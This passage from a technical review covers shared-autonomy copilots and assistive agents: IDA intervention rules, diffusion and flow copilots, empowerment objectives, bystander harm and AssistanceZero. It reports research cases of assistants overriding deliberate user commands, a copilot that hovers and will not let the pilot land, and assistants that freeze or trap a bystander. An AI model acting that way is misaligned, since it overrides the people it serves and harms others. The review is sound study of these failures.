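High up, IDA allows the pilot's action because it is better than the copilot's for the left site. Hindsight optimisation with equal probability on the three sites would have chosen the copilot's action, because its average value is 6.7, compared with 6.0 for the pilot's. Near the ground, the pilot's action is bad for every site, so IDA overrides it.

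The rule needs a set of goals to check and an expert's action values for each goal, but not an estimate of which goal the pilot has. McMahan and colleagues got the action values by training an expert in simulation with the goal visible. For continuous goals, they check 1,000 sampled goals, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

They also offer a proof that IDA does no worse than a near-optimal pilot, and no worse than the copilot when the pilot is very poor. The first guarantee is reasonable, since the copilot can rarely improve on a near-optimal pilot. The proof of the second has a gap, because it assumes that whenever IDA doesn't step in, the copilot's action is no better than the pilot's for any goal. The high-up case in the table is a counterexample. IDA leaves the pilot's action alone there, even though the copilot's is better for two of the three sites. If the pilot wants the middle site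 and steers left by mistake, IDA doesn't correct it.

#### Testing it with the wrong goals

In a game called Reacher, the pilot moves a two-jointed arm to targets that appear at random. McMahan and colleagues tested IDA with the real range of targets, and with two substitutes for it. One version treated the positions the arm might reach next as *faux goals*. In the other, the expert that supplied the action values had trained with only five fixed targets. The numbers are targets hit per minute:

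| Control | Expert pilot | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 18.8 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Copilot always on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDA | 18.8 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| IDA with faux goals | 18.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| IDA trained on five targets | 18.5 | 2.4 | 8.8 |

Both substitutes kept most of the expert's performance, though the noisy pilot gained only about half as much when the training targets were wrong. Even the expert hit nothing when the copilot was always on, probably because the copilot couldn't infer a precise target from the pilot's actions. Yet the same copilot doubled the noisy pilot's score when IDA let it act only when its action was better for every goal.

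The test that decides when the copilot intervenes may matter more than the diffusion model. In Lunar Lander, an always-on copilot built from an ordinary network brought the noisy pilot to 54% success, compared with 75% for the diffusion copilot. With the intervention test, both reached 83%.

#### Eight people in Lunar Lander

Eight people with no experience of the task each flew 90 episodes alone, 90 with the diffusion copilot always on and 90 with IDA. They weren't told which they were using.

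| Control | Success | Crash | Out of time | Landed in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

IDA's success rate was significantly higher than the other two ($p<0.01$). The always-on copilot crashed less, but it landed in the wrong place on one flight in seven and stayed in the air until time ran out on another one in seven. IDA removed nearly all of these failures but had a few more crashes. Participants found IDA easier than the always-on copilot and felt more in control with it. IDA stepped in mostly at the start, when the game gives the lander a random push, and just before touchdown.

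The comparison may be a little unfair to the older method. McMahan and colleagues used a noise ratio of 0.2, which they describe as the best setting from the 2023 study, but Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for Lunar Lander.

### Faster models and pretrained policies

Removing noise in many small steps takes time, so *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to jump from a noisy action to a clean one in a single step. *FlashBack* also treats the pilot's command as if it were already noisy, instead of adding noise to it. This should lead to a nearby expert action without the random switching between clusters in the steering example.

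With the laggy pilot in Lunar Lander, the new method took 0.9 milliseconds per action, compared with 13.6 for the 2023 method, and raised success from 75.7% to 87.7%. The higher success rate matters more here than the speed, because the game allows 20 milliseconds per step and both methods are fast enough. But the new method did worse with a pilot who steered in the right direction with too little force, succeeding 80.3% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the older method.

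Sun and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using 180 demonstrations that two people recorded in an hour. Ten participants then inserted pegs into holes, and success rose from 40 of 60 attempts (66.7%) to 50 of 60 (83.3%). *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) applies the noise ratio to whole driving plans, adjusting it to shift control from the driver to the copilot.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaced diffusion with a *flow model*, which learns a continuous path from noise to expert actions. Its system, GLOVES, runs the model backwards to score how unusual a proposed action is, and corrects only actions that look unusual. The pilot in these tests was another program that had been given the goal. On a real robot, GLOVES raised that program's success at plugging in a charger from 18 of 40 attempts to all 40.

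In a simulated slalom, the 2023 and 2025 methods hardly helped, because a short stretch of movement reveals little about which route the pilot has chosen. One version of GLOVES raised success there from 33.1% to 76.7%, but it needed a second model trained on recordings of the pilot program, whereas the 2023 method needs no data from the pilot.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough human study among these successors, used a ready-made policy as the copilot. The policy was a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study left the network unchanged and combined its commands with a person's in three ways. *Takeover* gives the person full control whenever they touch the controls, much as in the 2018 quadrotor study. *Blending* averages the two commands. The *cosine* method gives the network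 more weight the more closely its direction agrees with the person's.

Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup:

| Control | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
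| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With the real robot, all three methods did significantly better than the person alone. People were in control less than half the time and reported a lower workload. Even a network that almost always fails alone can evidently be a good copilot if a person gets it past the points where it goes wrong.

Blending gave no benefit in simulation. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction from the network's. Averaging two equal and opposite commands gives zero, so the arm stays still. Takeover and the cosine method give control to the person in that case. But the network had received a written instruction, so this result doesn't show how well a copilot can help with a goal it has no information about.

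### Goals that no demonstrator pursued

The 2023 method assumes that the demonstrations include whatever the pilot wants to do. Suppose every expert landed, but the pilot wants to hover above the surface to take photographs. At that height, all the recorded actions are part of a descent. The copilot therefore treats the thrust needed for hovering as a mistake and makes the craft descend.

The steering example has the same problem. A copilot that changes a clumsy −0.3 to −0.55 also makes that change when the pilot chose −0.3 on purpose.

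IDA doesn't solve this either. If every goal on its list is a landing site, descending may be better than hovering for all of them, and IDA would then take control from the pilot at every step. Faux goals could help, because staying in place would count as a possible goal. But in the Reacher tests the pilot still wanted to reach a point, as the experts had, so only the location of the goal was unfamiliar. Yoneda and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, so they didn't repeat Schaff and Walter's test, in which a copilot trained on landing was used to reach targets in the air.

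More varied demonstrations would make the copilot less likely to override deliberate commands, but also less able to correct clumsy ones. If the experts' steering in the example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, noise of 0.1 would move the pilot's −0.3 only to about −0.31, whether or not the pilot intended it. The FlashBack paper describes the same dilemma: training on clean demonstrations risks rejecting safe but unconventional movements, while training on varied ones makes it harder to tell which movements matter.

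A user study gives some evidence that this is a problem in practice. Fu and colleagues had 12 people do household tasks using SAPS, with a network fine-tuned on only some of those tasks. On the unfamiliar tasks, people succeeded about 67% of the time, even though they had told the network their goal. Some said SAPS "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 ranked it last of the four methods they tried. This is only indirect evidence about smaller diffusion copilots, because SAPS relies on a large pretrained network and Fu and colleagues were comparing it with their own system.

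## Preserving the human's options instead of serving a goal

A copilot trained on landings may force a pilot to land when they want to hover. Whether pilots want to land or hover, they need a craft that goes where they steer it. A copilot can be trained to provide that without a list of goals or recordings of experts, by increasing how much the person can bring about. The usual measure of this is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

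### Measuring options in bits

Suppose a person in a powered wheelchair can reach four squares of a floor in the next few moves, because a box blocks the doorway. A robot moves the box, and now the person can reach sixteen. Empowerment puts a number on this change:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)}\ I(A;S_T\mid s),\qquad I(A;S_T\mid s)=H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid A,s)$$

$A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions by the person, and $S_T$ is the resulting state. The entropy $H(S_T\mid s)$ is the uncertainty about that state before anyone knows the actions, and $H(S_T\mid A,s)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, the *mutual information*, measures how much of the outcome the person's actions determine. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the person could do without predicting what they will do.

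If the wheelchair always moves as commanded, the actions determine the final square and the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when every reachable square is equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares. So moving the box raises empowerment from $\log_2 4=2$ bits to $\log_2 16=4$ bits. The robot can calculate this without information about which of the sixteen squares the person wants.

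A second door into the same room would not increase empowerment, because it leads to no new squares. Empowerment also depends on how reliable the controls are. A joystick that always moves the wheelchair left or right as directed gives one bit per move, but one that goes the wrong way 10% of the time gives only 0.53 bits. A copilot can therefore raise empowerment by steadying a craft as well as by clearing a path.

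### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", turned this into a training objective:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward is the general reward, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

The researchers first compared preserving options with inferring the goal from a list. A simulated person on a grid walked straight towards a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but did not see the goal. In one set-up, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. In the other, four blocks surrounded the person in the centre. Each result comes from 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

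| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two goals, one correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two goals, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it from a list of every square | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |

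With a short, correct list, goal inference is the better choice. It failed when the list was wrong, and also when the list was complete but long, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither of them moved again. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move such a block, since a trapped person has few options. (A real person would probably have walked round the block or pointed at it, so the simulation makes this failure look more permanent than it need be.)

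But the empowering assistant was slower. In the centre, people using it took two and a half times as many steps as people whose assistant was given the goal. An assistant given the goal moves the one block in the way, while nothing leads the empowering assistant to start with that block. The step counts exclude failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the long list cover only the half of the trials that succeeded.

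#### A cheaper substitute for real-time use

Computing empowerment for a lander with continuous positions and speeds is too slow for training with a person at the keyboard. As a substitute, Du and colleagues simulated ten random action sequences from each state and measured the variance of the lander's final positions.

Variance depends on how far apart the simulated positions are, so it can be high even when the person has few places to go. Positions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 along a line have a variance of 25 but offer only two places, while positions of 4, 5, 6 and 7 offer four and have a variance of 1.25. Random disturbances can also spread the positions out while giving the person less control, so Du and colleagues have to assume that the noise is small and the same everywhere. On the grid, the variance substitute still succeeded in at least 99% of trials, but the average number of steps in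 the centre rose from 4.80 to 6.71.

In Lunar Lander, the copilot's reward still included landing at the hidden flags, as in the 2018 study, and its input included the pilot's last 20 actions. The experiment therefore tests what a small empowerment bonus adds to training with a hidden goal, not whether empowerment can replace the goal term.

With simulated pilots, the bonus raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 8.5% to 30.7% and the sensor pilot's from 2.8% to 10.8%. The laggy pilot's rate was about the same without the bonus (38.4%) and with it (37.3%). These are the best results for each pilot across several copilots, so they somewhat overstate how well both methods perform.

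Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot, in varied order and without being told how the two differed. The researchers had pretrained both copilots on the laggy pilot and kept training them as each person played. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it ($p<0.0001$). On a seven-point scale, players rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, $p=0.007$ after correcting for the number of questions). They also reported more control with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the correction. The bonus nearly doubled the success rate, but about two-thirds of flights with it still failed, and the paper includes no success rate for the same people flying alone.

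The copilot learned to level the craft and slow it down without being programmed to, because a steady lander can still go in many directions. Players said they sometimes lost control of the side thrusters as a result, but most used the extra stability to reach the flags.

### When keeping options open gets in the way

If the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ was too large, the copilot hovered and would not let the pilot land. This is probably because landing scores badly, since a craft on the ground can go almost nowhere while one in the air can go to many places. The best value in a search from 0.00001 to 10 was 0.001.

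Landing is one of many things people want that involve giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but no one wants an assistant that discourages parenthood for that reason. In the lander game, a small weight on empowerment limits the damage because the reward for landing counteracts it, but an assistant whose only objective is empowerment has no such reward to offset it.

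Empowerment also counts all options equally, even though some are more valuable than others. Suppose the robot in the wheelchair example can either move the box or hand the person a panel with 20 lights that switch on and off separately. The panel's $2^{20}$ settings add 20 bits, while the doorway adds two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that there is no limit to this problem: an assistant may choose broad influence over things that matter to no goal, even if the alternative would let the person attain every goal they might have. Empowerment also doesn't depend on which input does what. Swapping left and right on the joystick leaves it unchanged because the person can still reach the same squares, though they may now drive into a wall.

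Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead of reachable states:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

$C(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it, with later success counting for less. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. With $\zeta=2$, four goals that the person can certainly reach give 2 bits, while eight goals with a 50% chance each give $\log_2(8\times0.25)=1$ bit, so a few dependable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Under this measure, the panel of lights adds nothing unless someone has a goal that involves the lights.

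This measure requires a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each of them, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. It doesn't help the family either, since a child still puts many holidays out of reach. But the choice of measure matters in practice. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment, this measure and a third agreed on the best state only about half the time, and they don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

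### Learning to estimate a person's influence

Simulating random futures gets harder as the number of objects grows. Myers and colleagues replaced the simulation with a learned estimate, and changed what they were estimating. Their *effective empowerment* uses the person's actual policy instead of the most informative one possible:

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(a^h_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

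Here $s^+$ is a state drawn at random from later in the episode. A discount $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes states further in the future more likely to be drawn.

The estimator needs three networks. One summarises the current state together with the actions of the person and the robot, another does the same without the person's action, and the last summarises a future state. In training, the first two each have to pick the future that really followed from a batch of alternatives. This is *contrastive learning*, and it avoids having to predict the future in detail. Once training has gone well, subtracting the two matching scores gives, up to a constant,

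$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^h)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

Suppose a person in the hallway ends up in the kitchen 40% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after stepping left. If the person steps left and ends up in the kitchen, the robot receives a reward of $\log_2(0.8/0.4)=1$ bit. If the chance is 40% whatever the person does, the robot receives no reward. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, so the robot may spend several steps moving an obstacle that will matter later.

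On the block-moving grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the 2020 method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better, and the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitated human players played the part of the person.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random |
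|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random column is the most informative comparison, because neither of the other trained methods clearly beat random movement in any kitchen. Scores were 21% to 40% higher than with random movement, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain over the 2020 method. In one episode, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though finishing a second, nearly full pot might have been quicker. No real people took part in any of these tests, and the method requires the assistant to observe every action the person takes.

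### What the reward bound covers

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want. They assume that the person is noisily rational with reliability $\beta$, the exponential pilot model from earlier. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the person's long-run reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

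$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathcal{J}\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$$

where $e\approx2.718$. With $\beta=10$, an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and an effective empowerment of 4 guarantees at least 0.54.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a single early action can't carry more information about the distant future than about the person's reward function. In the very long run, the action no longer influences where the person ends up, so it is linked to that future only because both depend on the reward function. The second step assumes that the person is noisily rational, so if their choices hardly affect their reward, they choose almost at random and their actions reveal little about what they want. Informative actions therefore imply that the person's choices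 made a real difference to their reward.

The result only gives a lower bound on the reward. An assistant could raise effective empowerment from 1 to 4 while the average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.6, and both situations would satisfy the inequality. For a given effective empowerment, the bound also falls as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=100$, an effective empowerment of 4 guarantees a reward of only 0.054, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who pursue their goals most reliably.

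A more serious limitation is the assumption that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. Take a house with 16 rooms, and an assistant that can arrange the furniture in one of two ways:

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Success if all rooms are equally likely goals | Success if the kitchen is the goal 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every room except the kitchen is reachable | 3.9 bits | 94% | 10% |
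| The kitchen and three other rooms are reachable | 2 bits | 25% | 92% |

Counting rooms favours the first arrangement. That is right when nothing is known about the person, but bad for nearly everyone who lives in a house, because real goals are mostly concentrated like this. Effective empowerment depends on the person's behaviour as well as the floor plan, but concentrated goals cause a different problem there. If almost everyone in the hallway is going to the kitchen, their next step is predictable and so carries little information. The assistant then gets little reward for helping with the most common goal.

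Myers and colleagues note in an appendix that their argument can work for other distributions of rewards, but only with a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. Writing that term requires the designer to specify part of the goal.

### Coding assistants that stop at the decision

The same predictability is the central idea of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which studies assistants that suggest code as a person types. These assistants often write a long block that solves the wrong problem, and the person then has to fix it. When the next text is predictable, typing it gives the person little influence over the program, so the assistant should write that text and then stop.

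To build training examples, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and let a language model judge how likely the continuation is, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far})<\eta$$

With $\eta=0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three have a joint probability of 0.90, and including the fourth lowers it to 0.45. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the person. It can learn this from text alone, without user ratings.

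The rule works because a choice can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability, so predictable text is always safe to complete by this measure. But an unpredictable choice isn't always important. A variable's name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to the program, and the assistant will still leave it to the person.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, using a larger language model to simulate the programmer. One simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with an assistant trained this way and 7.0% with the best alternative. With a different programmer and a different assistant, the rates were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over one type of baseline, but only one pairing in the paper's tables shows a gain that large.

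Eighteen people then each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was the specially trained model, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| Measure | Empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
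| Preferred for practical use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for the empowerment assistant was statistically significant ($p=0.015$), though people did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant ($p=0.24$). Judging by the figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other, so they preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program. That fits the idea of leaving decisions to the person, but people may have liked it only because it interrupted them less often. The study measured preferences and editing, and the paper doesn't report whether either assistant helped people finish the program.

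The threshold in this study was also much looser than in the simulations. At $\eta=4$, a continuation counts as obvious if its probability is above about 6%. The researchers chose this value because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowering one person can take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant was trained, with a reward that never included the bystander, either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

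The researchers say that an assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often this happened:

| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
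| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the two came close, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the goal. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's options already accounted for a bystander moving at random. Maximising empowerment harmed bystanders less here, but partly as a side effect of how the researchers calculated it.

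The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. This second case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. If the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not have counted as harm.

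The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights in 106 layouts where the empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

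A plain sum doesn't care who has the options, either. Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that favours those with the least:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With two people and $\xi=1$, $P$ is 1 if each person has 2 bits. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the sum is the same but $P$ falls to −0.09, so an assistant that maximises $P$ would not take away a bystander's last options to give the user a few more. The proposal is supported so far by proofs and worked situations, with experiments left to a companion study.

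## Representing open-ended goals instead of relaxing them

A copilot trained on a relaxed goal can't help with the part of the goal its designer left out. The main alternative is to keep the whole goal in the model, treat it as uncertain, and make the set of possible goals very large or let it grow during the task. The copilot can then also help with what a particular person wants, such as where the next wall of a house should go. But it has to reason about far more goals than a few landing sites, and it needs some way to get them.

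### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the human knows the goal that the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the players' joint objective as

$$J(\pi_h,\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a^h_t,a^c_t;g)\right]$$

Here $a^h_t$ is the human's action, $a^c_t$ is the assistant's, and $g$ is a goal chosen at random at the start. The human's policy can depend on $g$, while the assistant's can depend only on the states and actions so far. Since the reward depends on the true goal and not on the human's ratings, the assistant gains no reward by making its work look better than it is. But a simulator has to calculate this reward during training, so the designer still needs goals that a computer can score.

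The players usually act separately, for example by each placing their own blocks. In shared autonomy, their actions must combine into one motion, but the goal is hidden in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues count Javdani's 2015 work as a small assistance game, and the 2018 copilot's training with hidden flags also fits the definition.

If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP in which the goal is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, prove that this is PSPACE-complete even when actions have fully predictable results, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast in every case. The hard cases in their proof are unusual, though, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

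### What uncertainty about the goal costs

Fern and Tadepalli also show that a very simple assistant can do well under more favourable conditions. In one of their examples, a person walks through a grid of rooms to fetch something, and an assistant opens a door before each step. If the door suits the person's goal, they go through it and save some effort. If not, they open a different door and have lost nothing.

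The assistant keeps a list of the goals that still fit the person's behaviour. It opens the door that suits the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start. Its *regret* is how much worse it does than an assistant that knows the goal, which here is just the number of wrong doors it opens. On average, this number is at most the entropy of the goal probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong doors}]\ \le\ -\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

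The proof works because every mistake rules out at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant opens the left door and the person takes the right one. This rules out every goal that the left door would have suited, so only goals that suit the right door remain. The assistant chose the left door because the goals it suits had at least as much total probability as the goals the right door suits, so the goals that remain have at most half the probability. After $n$ mistakes, the remaining goals have at most $2^{-n}$ of the original probability. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so there can be at most $-\log_2 p(g)$ mistakes.

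If four goals have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the assistant opens at most 1.75 wrong doors on average, however long the walk. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the limit is just under 10. Fern and Tadepalli construct a case in which every assistant makes at least half the number of mistakes given by the limit for equally likely goals, so no assistant could do much better in general.

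If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, the limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed probabilities are from the real ones. If the assistant gave a person's goal a one-in-a-thousand chance, it can still open at most nine wrong doors. If it gave the goal a probability of zero, there is no limit. Making the list of goals very long therefore adds fairly few wrong doors, but leaving out the true goal can add very many.

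The result assumes that wrong help does no harm, and that the person is competent and always accepts useful help. Neither assumption is safe for a copilot in Lunar Lander, where firing the wrong thruster changes the flight and may cause a crash.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues studied assistance with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A human player sees a transparent outline of a house and has to build it. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it sees only the blocks and the human's actions.

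The reward is the amount by which the players' actions reduce the remaining work:

$$R=d(s,g)-d(s',g)$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to finish the house, $s$ is the state before they act and $s'$ the state afterwards. A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but describes the reward like this.)

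If all $10^{400}$ plans were equally likely, the limit from the door example would be 1,328 mistakes, which guarantees little when a session has at most 1,500 steps. The limit also wouldn't strictly apply, because wrong blocks lose points. But the plans are houses that people designed, and houses have a lot in common. After the player has outlined the foundation, for instance, the assistant can dig it out with little idea of what will stand on it, though it needs much more specific information to add decorations.

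The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Like the 2018 copilot, a PPO assistant has to use the same reward to learn both what the human wants and how to help. The PPO assistant built none of the house. Before training, it put most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it soon learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built 7.2% of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to keep the human from working.

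#### Predicting the plan, then searching

AssistanceZero, their own method, separates predicting from acting. A neural network with memory reads the history of the session and produces four outputs:

| Output | What it estimates | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Probability of each block type at each location | The true plan |
| Human action | Probability of each possible next action by the human | What the simulated human did |
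| Policy | Which actions look promising for the assistant | The actions that the search preferred |
| Value | Total future reward | The reward that followed |

The first output makes the huge set of goals manageable because the network produces 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each of 1,100 locations, instead of $10^{400}$. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a wooden block belongs at some spot and a 30% chance that the spot should stay empty. Placing the block then has an expected reward of $0.7-0.3=0.4$, so it is worth doing.

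To plan further ahead, the assistant uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it has the rules. The assistant has no access to the human's next action or to the plan that determines the reward, so it uses the network's predictions of both.

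Each simulation starts from the current state and picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well so far or that the policy output recommends and the search has rarely tried. It then draws a human action from the network's predictions, adds both actions to the history and estimates the reward by averaging over possible plans:

$$\hat R=\sum_g \hat p(g\mid h')\,R(s,a^h,a^c;g)$$

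Here $h'$ is the history including the simulated actions. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the value output estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses the total to update its estimates for the earlier actions.

Because the predicted plan depends on $h'$, the search, unlike hindsight optimisation, can take into account that the human's later actions will reveal more of the plan.

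The search mattered only during training. In use, the assistant built 27.3% of the house with search off and 27.0% with it on, so the policy output already reflected what the search could add. The assistant did need memory, without which its net contribution was about zero (−0.6%). The 2018 copilot, by contrast, did better without memory, perhaps because it had only one hidden position to infer.

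#### Results in simulation and with people

The assistant's performance depended on which simulated human it trained with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared their behaviour with that of eight simulated humans. Programs trained only to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people built 25%. Assistants trained with these programs performed worst. The researchers chose a program that searches for rewarding actions but stays close to the recorded behaviour, and it built 26% in three minutes.

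With this simulated human, they compared three assistants on houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The autocomplete assistant learned from 10,000 simulated sessions with the plan deleted, much as Yoneda and colleagues deleted the goal from their recordings of experts. It acts only when it is confident about what the human will do next. The imitation assistant started from the same network and then learned to copy an experienced player who had helped people build. It had only nine recorded sessions of that player to learn from, so imitation might do better with more data.

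Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varied order and without being told which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

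Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too high, the player breaks a single block from the top row, and the assistant breaks the rest of the row. It has no special rule for this, but the network has learned from other houses that walls tend to have level tops, so one correction can change the plan for a whole row. Suppose the network gave each top-row block an 80% chance of belonging in the plan, and seeing the player break one lowered the chance for its neighbours to 10%. Breaking a neighbour would then have an expected reward of $0.9-0.1=0.8$.

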